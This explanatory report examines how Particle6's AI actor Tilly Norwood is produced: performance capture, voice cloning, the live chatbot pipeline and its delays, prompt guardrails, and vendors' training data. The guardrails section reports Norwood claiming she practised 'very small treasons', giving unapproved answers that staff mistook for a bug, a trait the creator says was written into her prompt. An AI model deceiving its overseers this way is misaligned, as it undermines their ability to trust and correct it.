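Here r is the length of the character's limb divided by the length of the actor's. If Van der Velden's wrist is 80 pixels to the right of her elbow and 60 below it, her forearm is 100 pixels long. If Norwood's forearm is 110 pixels long, r is 1.1, and the wrist moves to 88 pixels right of the elbow and 66 below it. The forearm's angle stays the same. In a flat stick figure, an arm that points at the camera looks short, so Cheng and colleagues have an image model redraw both people with their arms stretched out sideways, and measure the limbs in those images.

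The software treats the face differently, because a few dots around the eyes and mouth would capture too little of the expression. It crops the actor's face from each frame and compresses it into a short list of numbers meant to describe only the expression. Cheng and colleagues deliberately keep this list short, and during training they also change the size and colours of the cropped faces and add noise. Without such measures, the network could learn to copy the actor's features, and Norwood would start to look like Van der Velden.

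The video model then denoises a clip using these inputs. The software adds the stick figures to the noisy frames, feeds the expressions into every fifth of the network's 40 layers, and places the character's portrait next to the clip as a frame to keep unchanged. Cheng and colleagues recommend leaving the text prompt at a default because it has little effect at this stage.

Wan-Animate has two modes. In animation mode, the background comes from the character's picture instead of the actor's footage. In replacement mode, the software keeps the filmed set and replaces the actor with the generated character, using a small LoRA to match her lighting to the scene. Animation mode would suit a video set among the clouds, while replacement mode would suit a film with real locations.

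Long takes are harder to make because Wan-Animate generates video in pieces of 77 frames, or 3.2 seconds at 24 frames a second. It uses the last one or five frames of each piece to guide the next, so a 30-second take needs ten pieces. The model also receives the original portrait with each piece, which helps keep the face from drifting.

Wang and colleagues, who built the successor to Wan-Animate, write that systems which compress an actor's video in this way also lose subtle expressions and intricate hand movements. The model has to fill in what is lost, so a captured performance is still partly generated. Guy Ronen, chief operating officer of the AI start-up Arcana Labs, also told TheWrap that the technology still struggled with the nuances of an actor's performance. Van der Velden sees benefits for actors, and told the same reporter that they could perform in pyjamas and without make-up,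 and concentrate on emotion as they do in a rehearsal room.

Published tests don't establish how much of an actor's performance carries over to a generated character. In a small study by Cheng and colleagues, who developed Wan-Animate, 20 people compared pairs of videos and preferred Wan-Animate to Act-Two and to a ByteDance system. The developers' numerical tests rebuilt a person's video from the first frame of that same video, which is much easier than transferring a performance from one woman's face to another's.

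The tools improved a lot during 2026. Wan-Animate-2, from August, feeds the actor's video directly into the network instead of first reducing it to a stick figure and a compressed face. In the developers' own blind study, viewers preferred it to the first version in more than 70% of comparisons and mostly rated it equal to a leading commercial tool from Kling. Wan-Animate-2 also lets users choose among 48 camera positions with text instructions, so a director could change the camera angle after filming the actor. A lighter version runs at 24 frames a second on four graphics processors, though only at 400 by 720 pixels.

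Drama usually needs more than one person in a shot, but Cheng and colleagues trained Wan-Animate on single-character clips. *ReXMo* (2026), a system from November, can replace one or several people in a scene while preserving how they interact. If Particle6 has access to something similar, Norwood could play a scene opposite a live actor, with Van der Velden standing in for her during filming.

### Eighteen people, twelve names

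"Take the Lead" opens with a statement that 18 "real humans" made it. Particle6 names eleven kinds of job, including executive producer, production designer, costume designer, creative prompter, comedy writer and actor. It hasn't explained what the costume designer did, but presumably someone had to choose clothes and describe them, or find pictures of them, for the image models.

For *Giving Credit Where Credit is Due*, an article in the student publication SCAD Connector, a journalist looked for the names of the 18 contributors. The journalist found none in the video, its YouTube description, or the character's social media accounts, and Particle6's website named only Van der Velden. The only list of contributors was in a LinkedIn post by the studio, and it had 12 names. Particle6's project page refers to "the credits" but lists roles rather than names.

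The writer believes that people did make the video and does not accuse Particle6 of lying. Outsiders can't check the number because six names are missing, but that doesn't show it is wrong, since companies often leave freelancers out of a post. A headcount is also a poor measure of the amount of work, because a costume designer might have spent a day on the project or a month. The figure of more than 30 for the whole studio has the same problem, and the studio has other clients. Van der Velden's estimate of a month for *AI Commissioner* is more informative because it at least measures time.

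### What is planned for "Misaligned"

Particle6 has confirmed very little about how it will make *Misaligned*. It calls the film its first AI feature, and Van der Velden has promised "the very latest tools", which suggests that the studio will choose many of them late. The Washington Times (2026) reported on 8 July that the film had no release timeline. The story takes place in the Tillyverse, the cloud-based digital world where the studio's AI characters live, so the film may need no real locations.

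Particle6 has not confirmed IBM's guess that the film will mix generated and captured scenes, but the guess fits the studio's work so far. Van der Velden had already combined the two methods by the time she spoke to Priestley, and she used capture for the anonymous director's scenes. It would make sense to capture close dialogue and generate distant figures and stunts from prompts, though this is speculation. Considine's description of the team includes actors, so others besides Van der Velden may also play Norwood.

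The continuity problem that IBM expects would affect Tilly's mannerisms as well as her face. Captured shots would carry Van der Velden's way of walking, listening and pausing, while prompted shots would have the model's typical versions, so cutting between them would be like cutting between two performers. Capturing every important shot would solve much of the problem, but it would require more acting and allow less automation.

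At the *AI Commissioner* rate of four seconds a day, one person would also need 1,350 days, or about 45 months, to make a 90-minute film. Thirty people working separately could in theory do it in 45 days. But scenes in a feature depend on each other in a way that jokes in a sketch don't, and audiences will expect better acting than the short demonstration offered.

IBM recommends keeping a record of which model made which shot. The advice is sound, though IBM has a commercial reason to give it because it sells software for managing AI. If a supplier withdraws a model halfway through production, the studio may have to remake shots with a different one, and would need the prompt, the reference pictures and any footage of the actor to get close to the original. Particle6 hasn't said whether it keeps such a record.

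The studio's tools change quickly. The picture for the short film *Architectrix* on Tilly Norwood's website has a file name that begins "openart-gpt-image-2-edit" and later includes "gigapixel". This suggests that the picture was edited with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 through OpenArt, a site that offers many companies' models, and then upscaled in a Topaz program. A number in the name, read as a computer timestamp, corresponds to 1 June 2026. Broadcast's list of suppliers from eleven months earlier included Topaz but not OpenArt or GPT Image 2.

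## Her voice and her live conversation

Norwood's voice comes from different software in different productions. For *AI Commissioner*, the video model Veo 3 generated the speech along with the picture, and the studio copied and repaired voices with ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech. The singing in "Take the Lead" came from the music generator Suno. In live interviews, ElevenLabs' software turns each reply into speech.

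### Speech, repairs and singing

Google says Veo 3 removes noise from compressed sound and video together, which is why the words and lip movements usually match. But a recurring character's voice, like her face, can change from clip to clip. The studio probably picked a voice it liked from one clip, copied it with ElevenLabs and laid the copy over the others, though Broadcast doesn't describe the steps.

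Suno generates vocals and accompaniment from lyrics and a description of a style. Brodesser-Akner reports that Van der Velden got the song by feeding ChatGPT an essay she had written for Variety, while Particle6 says in its press release that Suno generated it. Both accounts can be true if ChatGPT wrote the lyrics and Suno generated the music and vocals, which is a common way to use the two. Particle6 also jokes in the release that not needing to breathe helps Norwood with a song that some might call "unsingable".

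That process does not link Norwood's singing voice to her speaking voice, so the two synthetic voices are different unless the studio took steps to match them.

### How text-to-speech and voice cloning work

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, often 24,000 for each second of speech. Many speech systems shorten the list with a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into tokens and can turn the tokens back into sound. Meta's EnCodec, for example, can represent a second of speech as 75 groups of eight tokens, or 600 tokens in all. A text-to-speech network then generates the tokens in order, much as a language model generates words:

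p(a | y, v) = p(a₁ | y, v; w) · p(a₂ | a₁, y, v; w) · p(a₃ | a₁, a₂, y, v; w) · …

Here, a is the sequence of sound tokens, y is the text to be spoken, v is a sample or numerical description of a voice, and w is the weights, as before. ElevenLabs hasn't published its design, so this is the general approach in its simplest form. Microsoft researchers demonstrated it in 2023 with VALL-E, which imitated a speaker from a three-second recording.

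The network can clone a voice because the developer trains it on recordings of thousands of people, and the pitch, accent and pace stay much the same within each recording. To predict the next token well, the network has to continue in the voice it was given. When a user supplies a new voice as v, the network therefore produces new sentences in that voice without any change to its weights.

ElevenLabs calls this instant cloning and recommends a minute or two of clean speech. Its professional version fine-tunes the model on at least half an hour of recordings. Customers can also describe a voice in words and have the software generate one, or convert a recorded reading into another voice while keeping the original timing and stress. Conversion would suit the captured scenes, where Van der Velden could speak Norwood's lines as she acts them. Particle6 hasn't said which of these methods it uses.

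No published account of how Norwood was made names a person whose voice was the model for hers. There may be no such person, because the studio could have copied a voice that Veo 3 generated or had one generated from a description. It could also have recorded an actor, or Van der Velden herself. Van der Velden told Priestley that copyright protects Norwood's voice too, but this is weak evidence of where the voice came from. British and American copyright law can protect a recording but not the sound of a voice itself, and the studio could own recordings of a human voice or a synthetic one.

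### One exchange, from microphone to face

According to Brodesser-Akner, the live Norwood uses ElevenLabs for her voice and ChatGPT for her "brain", and Tavus "brought it all together". Tavus sells talking video figures to other businesses and lets them add a language model and a voice from elsewhere. Particle6 has not published a diagram, so the steps below are based on how such systems normally work. The example is the first question Brodesser-Akner asked on her second day, "Where are you from?"

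1. The laptop sends sound from its microphone and pictures from its camera over the internet, as in any video call.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text while she is still talking.
3. Turn-detection software decides whether she has finished. A simple version waits for a fixed stretch of silence. Better ones also use the words and the intonation, because "Where are you from" sounds complete and "Where are you" might not be.
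4. A vision model turns some of the camera pictures into a short description, such as a woman resting her chin on her hand.
5. The language model receives the character prompt, the conversation so far, the description and the new question, and generates a reply word by word.
6. The speech software turns the first phrase into sound while the language model is still producing the rest.
7. The rendering software calculates mouth shapes and head movements from that sound, draws the frames and sends them back to the laptop.

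The language model has no memory between replies, so the software sends it the prompt and the transcript every time. The 15-page prompt that Edwards described would be perhaps 10,000 tokens long. Brodesser-Akner felt that with each question she was "essentially starting over". That is close to how the model works, although the transcript should let it refer back to earlier answers.

Each handover also loses information. A transcript doesn't normally record whom a remark was meant for, and on the first day Norwood answered a joke that Brodesser-Akner had made to Particle6's publicist, Michelle Waldron. Norwood had just greeted "you two" when three people were in the frame, a mistake that probably started in the vision step. When Edwards asked whether she could see him over poor wifi, she replied, "Loud and clear!" The model may have received the wrong words or produced the phrase that usually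 follows a question about a bad connection.

Tavus normally makes a talking figure, which it calls a replica, by training on a couple of minutes of video of someone speaking and listening. Particle6 hasn't said how it made the talking figure of Norwood, but if it used this method, it would have had to supply generated or captured footage of her.

### Where the pause comes from

People leave very short gaps between turns in conversation. In 2009, Stivers and colleagues found an average gap of about 0.2 seconds before answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. To reply as quickly, a chain like Norwood's has to complete several steps in that time. No one has published timings for her system, but suppliers' figures and a few assumptions allow a rough estimate.

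| Step | Delay (milliseconds) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Silence before the system decides the speaker has finished | 500 | Default setting in OpenAI's tool for live voice apps |
| First token of the reply | 500 | Assumption for a fast language model |
| Rest of the first phrase | 150 | Assumption: 15 tokens at 100 a second |
| First sound | 75 | ElevenLabs' figure for its fast Flash model, without network time |
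| First frames of the face | 200 | Assumption: five frames at 25 a second |
| Network trips between companies | 200 | Assumption |
| **Total** | **1,625** | |

Speech recognition adds little delay because it can finish during the half-second of silence. Even with every part working well, the total delay is about 1.6 seconds, eight times the gap between turns in human conversation. Tavus has advertised responses in about 0.6 seconds. That requires a faster language model than the one assumed here, and software that predicts the end of a turn instead of waiting for silence.

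The wait would be much longer if the software held back the voice until the whole reply was ready. Generating a 220-token reply would then add 2.2 seconds to the wait instead of 0.15, bringing the total to about 3.7 seconds. A model set to reason before answering could add several more seconds. OpenAI's early voice mode linked speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis in the same way, and the company said in 2024 that it took 5.4 seconds on average with GPT-4. Its replacement, GPT-4o, handled sound directly in one model and averaged 0.32 seconds.

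### Two days in London

Brodesser-Akner interviewed Norwood on two consecutive days in spring 2026. The swelling head and long pauses occurred on the first day, when Norwood's replies were also short and rather rude. When Brodesser-Akner asked whether she seemed to be listening, Norwood said, "Not consistently."

Overnight, Mark Whelan, who runs strategy and operations at Particle6, read the transcript and adjusted the ChatGPT prompts. He also asked ChatGPT how to update Norwood to make her come across as "a more natural human being". The next day, Brodesser-Akner found that Norwood's head kept its shape and her pauses were shorter.

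A new prompt can easily explain the change in manner. On the second day, Norwood joked at her own expense and told Brodesser-Akner that she liked her. Her longest printed answer also grew from 37 words on the first day to 163 on the second, which takes about a minute to say. Brodesser-Akner edited and condensed both conversations, so the true lengths may differ, but editing alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

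Prompts can also affect the pause. A shorter prompt takes less time to process, and an instruction to open with a brief phrase lets the speech software start sooner. Her second-day answers often begin that way, with "Yes, in a sense" or "A bit, yes". Since the answers got longer while the pauses got shorter, the system is very unlikely to have been waiting for complete replies on the second day, though it may have been on the first. Fixing that would mean changing the software's settings rather than the prompt, and a less busy network or a faster model would also have shortened the pause.

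The swelling head is harder to explain, because the rendering software works from the sound and its stored model of the face and never receives the character prompt. A different prompt could have helped only indirectly. For example, if the head swelled while the figure was switching from listening to speaking, a quicker reply might have made the switch smoother. More likely, somebody changed or restarted another part of the system that night. Whelan's question to ChatGPT was broad enough that the advice could have covered more than wording, but Brodesser-Akner mentions only the prompts.

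The two days show how quickly the studio can revise her personality. They are poor evidence of which change had which effect, because several things changed at once.

### The prompt and its guardrails

Van der Velden told Priestley that Particle6 was working on a "prompt terminal for her brain", which would let creative people interact with Norwood "autonomously". She didn't explain the term, but it sounds like a screen where a director or writer could type instructions to the character without going through the studio's staff. It may have become the interactive version that reporters met later in the year.

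Writing the character is a separate job at Particle6, which has a "head of character", Van der Velden told Webb in *IBC keynote Eline van der Velden on creating AI actor Tilly Norwood*, an interview for FEED magazine. She told Priestley that the process was like raising a child from birth to 18 in a couple of months. The studio can also undo that work in an afternoon with a prompt. By November, she was describing Norwood's personality to Edwards as "warm and engaging", though Norwood would probably not have struck most people that way in the first London interview.

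A prompt sets general tendencies, and the model generates the specific replies. For example, Van der Velden told Edwards that Norwood had praised her "lovely blonde hair" without being instructed to be nice to her, so the compliment came from the general warmth in the prompt and what the camera showed.

In one of her more alarming lines, Norwood told Edwards that she had been practising "very small treasons" by giving unapproved answers that the humans took for a bug. Van der Velden says a taste for small deceptions is written into the prompt, so the remark fits the character and isn't evidence that the system was evading anyone. Van der Velden also said that Norwood keeps to her guardrails very well.

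Van der Velden told Priestley that those guardrails stop Norwood talking about certain topics, but Priestley doesn't list them. Politics is evidently one. Lunt (2026), in *AI “actor” Tilly Norwood says she is “not a threat”*, an interview for the student newspaper The Boar, raised British politics, and Norwood changed the subject to her managers. When NBC News asked her whether Hollywood actors should speak out on politics, she said that she was "programmed to steer clear of political endorsements", according to an extract in Celebitchy's *AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood on why it isn’t paid* (2026). The different replies suggest that the prompt contains an instruction to avoid politics, which the model words differently each time, since a fixed filter would be more likely to give the same reply. The language model's developer also trains limits into it, so outsiders can't tell from a single refusal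 whose rule it was.

Lunt's interview also gives some idea of what else the prompt contains. She found Norwood formulaic, "like a more sophisticated Siri", repeating sentences and saying little beyond agreeing with her. But Norwood answered questions about AI in film and the environment very thoroughly, and claimed that a two-minute interview uses less than a glass of water. A language model can't measure its own water use, so the studio probably put the figure, or at least the argument, into the prompt.

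In several interviews, Norwood asked the interviewer questions in return. Eastern Eye's *Tilly Norwood Makes Journalist Answer Her Questions* (2026) focuses on this habit, NBC noticed it, and she had also done it in London. Asking questions keeps a conversation going, and it has a technical advantage, because a question makes it clear that it's the other person's turn to speak.

### The September 2026 appearances

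Van der Velden planned to introduce the interactive Norwood on stage at IBC, an annual broadcasting technology trade fair in Amsterdam. Norwood was to join her "virtually" for the opening keynote, according to TVBEurope's *IBC2026 Conference focuses on AI, disruption and trust in content*. IBC's session page, *Disrupt, Innovate, Create* (2026), gives the date as 11 September and lists Van der Velden and "Tilly Norwood, AI Superstar" as the speakers.

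The fair took place, and Priestley (2026), in *IBC attendees down by just over 2,000*, reported on its attendance and awards four days after the scheduled keynote. The promotional website Tilly Norwood also lists "keynotes" among her 2026 appearances, without giving locations. The session therefore probably went ahead, but no published eyewitness account confirms that Norwood spoke at it or describes how well the system worked in a hall.

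IBC would not have been her first live conversation in any case. That week, several news sites reported on a video interview she gave to CNN. Financial News' *First Media Interview for ‘AI Actor’ Tilly Norwood* (2026) dates it to 8 September and calls it her first media interview, crediting the film publication Cineplay for the story. The *Times* had interviewed her months earlier, so the CNN interview was at most her first for television. Other outlets soon interviewed her too, and quotations from these interviews are easy to mix up. For instance, her remark that she can be "in 16 places at once" comes from NBC.

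The South Korean news site Edaily reports that in the CNN interview, Norwood correctly described the reporter's grey button-up shirt but failed to recognise Van der Velden. A vision model can describe clothes without preparation, but it can recognise a particular person only if it has a stored picture or description to compare her with. OpenAI also restricts its models from identifying real people by their faces.

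The reporter also asked Norwood to act out hearing that her dog had died. She couldn't do it on the spot, and the performance was ready only after the interview, following several revisions to the prompts. This fits Ζώταλη's report that Norwood refused to improvise at the press conference. Journalists interview a Tavus figure, which is built to talk and listen. It can't show them much acting, because a scene of grief needs a video model or a human performer. The finished dog scene presumably came from her generative mode.

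CBS News' *Why my interview with AI actor Tilly Norwood creeped me out* (2026) reports that within a minute, Norwood told the reporter the reporter's exact age and the part of the United States she came from. It wasn't clear how. Software can estimate an age from a face, but it would get it exactly right only by luck. An accent would reveal the region only if some part of the system analysed the sound, because a plain transcript doesn't record it. A simpler possibility is that somebody had put notes about the reporter into the prompt, though there's no direct evidence for that either.

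On Piers Morgan's show, the actor Tom Conti asked whether Norwood's co-stars in *Misaligned* were real. She began to answer in English and switched to Cantonese mid-sentence. When Morgan asked about the switch, she called it "a little hiccup", but *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Starts Speaking Cantonese Mid-Interview* (Alston, 2026) reports that her creators later said it was intentional. Her explanation isn't evidence of a fault, because the language model has no record of its own faults and was responding to Morgan's complaint. The creators' explanation is possible, since a line in the prompt would be enough to cause the switch. But it could also have been accidental, because language models sometimes slip into another language and a multilingual voice will read out whatever text it gets. Particle6 could settle the matter by publishing the instruction.

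The public could also talk to her through a service called Talking Tilly. Lunt reports that the first two minutes were free and that callers then paid a small fee. Loupia (2026) reported in *Vous voulez parler à cette actrice IA ?*, an article for the French technology site Clubic, that Xicoia made callers everywhere scan their faces first to prove their age, and analysed their emotions throughout the call. This is consistent with the chain that Brodesser-Akner described, since Tavus sells emotion analysis. Xicoia planned to close the service for good on 27 September, the day after The A.V. Club reported on Norwood's return to the Zurich Film Festival. The interactive version evidently remained in use, since Edwards was talking to it in Lisbon two months later.

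## What "trained" means, and what the training data were

SAG-AFTRA, the American film and television actors' union, objects that the program behind Norwood was trained on performers' work. Tom's Guide reports that the studio won't release her dataset, and Van der Velden stresses that nobody trained Norwood on proprietary data. They are using "training" to describe different activities, which explains most of the apparent contradictions.

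### Three activities called training

Technology companies train the base models. Google trained Veo 3, for example, and Particle6 had no part in it. One product can also contain several models with separate training data. NVIDIA's guide *Fine-tune FLUX.1-dev 12B model using Dreambooth LoRA for custom image generation* lists two text encoders, CLIP and T5, alongside the main network of the image generator FLUX.1. OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, and Google trained T5 on a cleaned-up copy of part of the web. A picture made with FLUX.1 therefore depends on data collected by OpenAI, Google and the developer of FLUX.1.

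Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished base model on a much smaller collection, which might be 20 pictures of Norwood.

Prompting a model and selecting from its outputs do not change its weights. Van der Velden did this kind of work when she made about 2,000 attempts at a face and spent a long time on the conversation prompt.

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model itself. However many prompts Van der Velden writes for a scene in Veo 3, a stranger who opens it the next day gets the same model she used. If Particle6 had fine-tuned a model, it would own an altered copy that behaved differently from everyone else's.

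The separation isn't perfect, because a customer's prompts can end up in a vendor's later training. OpenAI uses conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models unless the user opts out, but it doesn't use those from business accounts. Some of the prompts used to create Norwood may therefore have helped train a later version of ChatGPT. Nobody has reported which kind of account Van der Velden used.

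### The public statements side by side

| Statement | Activity it fits |
|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA, quoted by Brodesser-Akner: a computer program "trained on the work of countless professional performers" | A vendor's training |
| Van der Velden to The Ankler: models train on billions of items, which should be "properly licensed and paid for" | A vendor's training |
| Van der Velden to the Hollywood Reporter, quoted by Celebitchy: "trained on the whole of humanity" | A vendor's training |
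| Tom's Guide: the studio won't release "the specific dataset" | Fine-tuning, if there was any |
| Priestley: Norwood "has not been trained on any proprietary data" | Unclear |
| The Ankler's interviewer: Van der Velden "works only with licensed material" | Unclear |
| Tom's Guide: 2,000 iterations to "teach" the AI to act | Prompting and selection |
| Van der Velden to Webb: people "prompt and decide on characters and personality" | Prompting and selection |

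The union's wording is more careful than that of many articles that repeat it. In its statement, the program was trained and Norwood is what the program generates. Derho, in *Particle6*, a profile for Resident magazine, instead asks what datasets "are training these synthetic performers". The vendors would have most of the data that shaped Norwood, and her studio, Particle6, has probably never seen it, although saying that the performer was trained makes it seem natural to ask the studio for it.

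Van der Velden's view of who should pay for training data has changed. In July 2025 she told Broadcast that payment was a matter for the technology companies and the rights holders, and that she doesn't ask a director she hires whether they paid for everything that trained them. By November she was saying that the companies should pay. She also worried that ordinary people whose data had gone into the models would see none of the money. In May 2026 she told de Jong that she hoped the companies had paid properly, but that this was "not always fully transparent".

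Her account of the facts has been more consistent. She says that other companies did the training, on a vast amount of material, and that she doesn't know exactly what it was. This is believable partly because it is inconvenient for her, since a studio that sells AI production would much rather tell clients that all the data had been licensed.

She is also broadly right about what happens after training. She told the Hollywood Reporter that unless a prompt asks for a particular person, the model is "not pulling that data from the data set". An ordinary image model doesn't look anything up when it generates a picture. But its weights were determined by the training data, so every picture depends on that data as a whole. Whether a particular person's face can appear in a picture is a separate question.

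### Whether the statements can all be true

The statement about proprietary data has three possible meanings:

- Particle6 did not train a model on a private collection of its own.
- Particle6 did not build Norwood from pictures of a particular actor.
- No model behind her learned from material that somebody owns.

The last is false, since Google and Suno have both acknowledged training on material that includes other people's copyrighted work. The other two are plausible, and the second fits the context best. Priestley follows the sentence with a quotation in which Van der Velden says she didn't want to infringe on anyone's likeness or make a deepfake. The sentence is a paraphrase, so "proprietary" may not have been her word.

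The claim about licensed material is weaker. The interviewer makes it in the introduction to the Ankler interview, and nothing in the published transcript supports it as a general rule. It could be true of what the studio puts into the tools. Van der Velden says in the interview that Particle6 makes digital twins of actors only with their explicit consent and fair compensation, which amounts to a licence. But the claim can't extend to the base models, because she also hopes that the court cases over payment for training data will be settled. Four months after the interview, the studio released a song made with Suno, whose makers had told a court that they trained on music from all over the open internet.

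Tom's Guide says the studio refuses to release the dataset, but it isn't clear which data Caswell requested. She may have asked Particle6 for the data behind the base models, which it doesn't have, and mistaken its inability to release them for a refusal. Or she may have asked for a small collection of Norwood's own pictures, which the studio could well have. Either request would be compatible with what Van der Velden told Priestley about using publicly available tools.

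There is no evidence that the company behind Tilly Norwood trained a model on a large private collection of actors' performances, and the cost alone makes it unlikely. When Meta trained its Movie Gen video model in 2024, it used on the order of 100 million videos and a billion pictures, and up to 6,144 high-end graphics processors. Renting that many processors at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $295,000 a day, or nearly $9 million a month, not counting footage or staff. A company of some 30 people that can rent Veo 3 has little reason to attempt this.

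### What a dataset of her own would contain

Norwood does not need a dataset of her own. A reference picture and a prompt are enough to produce new images of her, and the 15 pages of instructions are enough for her conversation. Parts of the system may still have been trained on material made specially for her.

The talking figure that reporters met is the part most likely to have been trained on data of Norwood. If Particle6 made it in Tavus's normal way, the dataset is a couple of minutes of video of her. Two minutes at 25 frames a second is 3,000 frames. A professional voice clone from ElevenLabs would add some recorded speech, and a LoRA would add a few dozen pictures of her face.

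Filmmakers working with Google's researchers did fine-tune models for two of Google's own film projects. Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’* reports that, for an animated short, researchers built tools that let the artists fine-tune custom versions of Veo and Imagen on just a few examples of their artwork. Google's *Behind “ANCESTRA”* describes how a film's team, needing footage of a baby in the womb, fine-tuned an Imagen model to match the style of reference images.

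Flux, which Broadcast lists among the tools for the July 2025 sketch, would have been easier for Particle6 to fine-tune. Anyone can download the weights of its "dev" version. NVIDIA's guide explains how to fine-tune that version to generate new characters on a single desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, and how to load the result into ComfyUI, the program named in one of the studio's job adverts. The studio could therefore have done this, but Broadcast doesn't say which version of Flux the studio used, and some versions run only on a vendor's servers.

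Google publicised its fine-tuning, and a studio that markets its expertise in AI might be expected to do the same. Particle6's silence is therefore evidence that it didn't train anything substantial, but only weak evidence, because after the autumn of 2025 announcing that it had "trained" Norwood would have brought the studio more trouble.

The critics want to know which performers' work the video and voice models were trained on, and publishing a dataset of Norwood's own pictures would not show that.

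### The "proprietary creative process" and DeepFame

In the press release for "Take the Lead", Particle6 says it used readily available AI tools "combined with its proprietary creative process". This might suggest more extensive in-house training, but "proprietary" describes the process. A studio's process can include its prompts, its reference pictures, the order in which it uses the tools and its editing habits, and all of these can be trade secrets without the studio changing any model's weights. The jobs listed in the release include a creative prompter and a creative technologist, but no machine-learning researcher or engineer. A creative technologist could train a LoRA, but would be unlikely to build a video model.

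DeepFame is harder to assess. When Van der Velden launched Xicoia in September 2025, the trade magazine Televisual described DeepFame as a "proprietary avatar personality engine" that Particle6 had developed. Xicoia's characters were to hold unscripted conversations, respond to trends in real time and adapt their tone to each social media platform. The company planned more than 40 characters and intended to license DeepFame to others. Broadcast gave much the same description, and neither magazine mentioned any model training. Derho quotes advertising copy that describes DeepFame as creating "hyper-realistic digital avatars", which covers appearance as well as personality.

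A software engine is any component that does a program's main work, and it needn't contain a trained model. DeepFame could be a program that stores each character's backstory and earlier conversations, assembles the prompt and sends everything to another company's language model. Building such a program would take real engineering, and Particle6 could fairly call it proprietary.

Later descriptions of Norwood fit this reading. Brodesser-Akner doesn't mention DeepFame among the products that run the live version. Van der Velden gave stronger evidence when she told Edwards that the 15-page prompt works equally well on any major language model. A personality trained into one model's weights wouldn't carry over to another model. If her claim is right, the conversational Norwood depends on little or no fine-tuning of the language model.

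The engine may also have been less finished than the launch publicity suggested. In November 2025 Van der Velden compared Norwood to an onion, telling The Ankler that the studio had done the "outer edge" and was now working on the layers underneath. She told RNZ, in *AI actress Tilly Norwood could soon do her own interviews*, that she was still building the character's brain, which took "a lot of human ideas and input". According to de Jong's interview, the system was still not fully tuned or approved in May 2026. DeepFame is therefore good evidence that Particle6 wanted a product it could license, but it does little to show that the company trained a model.

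### What the vendors have disclosed

The data that matters most to the argument is in the hands of the companies whose tools Particle6 used. Their own descriptions are short.

| Vendor and tools | Used for | What the vendor has said about its data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Veo 3, Imagen 4 | Clips, voices and stills | Veo 3: video, sound and pictures, captioned by Google's Gemini models, and including YouTube videos. Imagen 4: captioned pictures | Which videos and pictures |
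| ByteDance: Seedance | Animating stills | Video from public and licensed collections | The names of the collections |
| Black Forest Labs: Flux | Variations on characters and settings | Millions of paired pictures for its editing model, Kontext | The main collection behind FLUX.1 |
| Runway | Variations on characters and settings | "Curated, internal datasets" | What is in them |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT | Scripts, live conversation and possibly the face | Public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and trainers | Which books, scripts and pictures |
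| ElevenLabs | Speech | Very little about its speech models | Whose voices |
| Suno | The song "Take the Lead" | Tens of millions of recordings from the open internet | A list of them |

Most of the tools in the table come from Broadcast's list for *AI Commissioner*, so even if all seven companies disclosed their training data in full, that might not cover the unnamed model that generated Norwood's original face.

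Google's training data matter most because Veo 3 generated people, movement and speech for the sketch. In June 2025 Google confirmed to CNBC that it trains Gemini and Veo 3 on YouTube videos, but said it uses only a subset and honours its agreements with creators and media companies. YouTube holds about 20 billion videos, so even 1% would be 200 million. The site has many trailers, film clips, television scenes and interviews with actors. Some of these are almost certainly in the training data, so the union's claim that the program learned from professional performers is very probably right for Veo 3. But no one outside Google can say which performers, or how much of the data they make up.

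Google has become less open about the pictures it uses to train its image models. Its 2022 paper on the first Imagen named two sources: LAION-400M, a public list of about 400 million captioned pictures on the web, and about 460 million of Google's own pairs of pictures and text. The company's published description of Imagen 4 names no collection. A group of artists sued Google over Imagen in 2024, and their complaint relied on the earlier disclosure. Such suits may be one reason companies now publish less.

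Suno has made the frankest admission, but only after the major record companies sued it in June 2024. In its court reply that August, it said its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, excluding those behind paywalls and passwords. This is stronger evidence than a press report because Suno made the admission in a legal filing, against its own interest. Warner Music settled with Suno in November 2025, and Suno said it would replace its existing models with licensed ones during 2026. Particle6 released "Take the Lead" in March 2026 and hasn't said which version of Suno it used.

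The main evidence about Runway's training data is an internal spreadsheet that a former employee leaked to 404 Media, which published it in July 2024. It listed YouTube channels for the company's video model, including Disney's and Netflix's, and linked to sites with pirated films. 404 Media couldn't establish that Runway had trained on everything in the list. Runway also has some licensed material, including from a 2024 deal to build a custom model on the film library of the studio Lionsgate. The Ankler's interviewer put Runway among the companies "working with licensed data", which is misleading because it is true of only part of Runway's work.

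The evidence on OpenAI concerns mostly text. According to records in a lawsuit by authors, the company took two sets of books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and later deleted them. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had also transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. The newspaper is suing OpenAI, but its report was detailed. Transcripts on that scale would include many interviews with actors. OpenAI has said that it trained its image models on public and licensed pictures, with Shutterstock among its partners.

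Two audiobook narrators, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, sued ElevenLabs in 2024. They alleged that the company had used their recordings without permission and that two of its standard voices imitated them. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Nothing connects either narrator with Norwood's voice.

There is less evidence about what ByteDance and Black Forest Labs used as training data. TheWrap reports that a user's Seedance 2.0 clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting led several studios to send ByteDance cease-and-desist demands. Those demands are accusations, and they concern a later version than the one Particle6 used in July 2025. The founders of Black Forest Labs earlier helped create Stable Diffusion, which was trained on web pictures listed by LAION. They may have used similar data for Flux, but their earlier work doesn't prove it.

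### What disclosure laws will add

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this requirement covers large models that generate pictures or video from text, as well as language models. It is less clear whether it covers models that only produce music.

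The duty began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the European market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *AI Commissioner* came out in July 2025, so every model used in it was released before the cut-off. The first European summaries for those models may therefore appear two years after the sketch, or never, if a vendor withdraws a model first. Newer models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which Particle6 seems to have used for *Architectrix*, have to comply from the day they go on sale in Europe.

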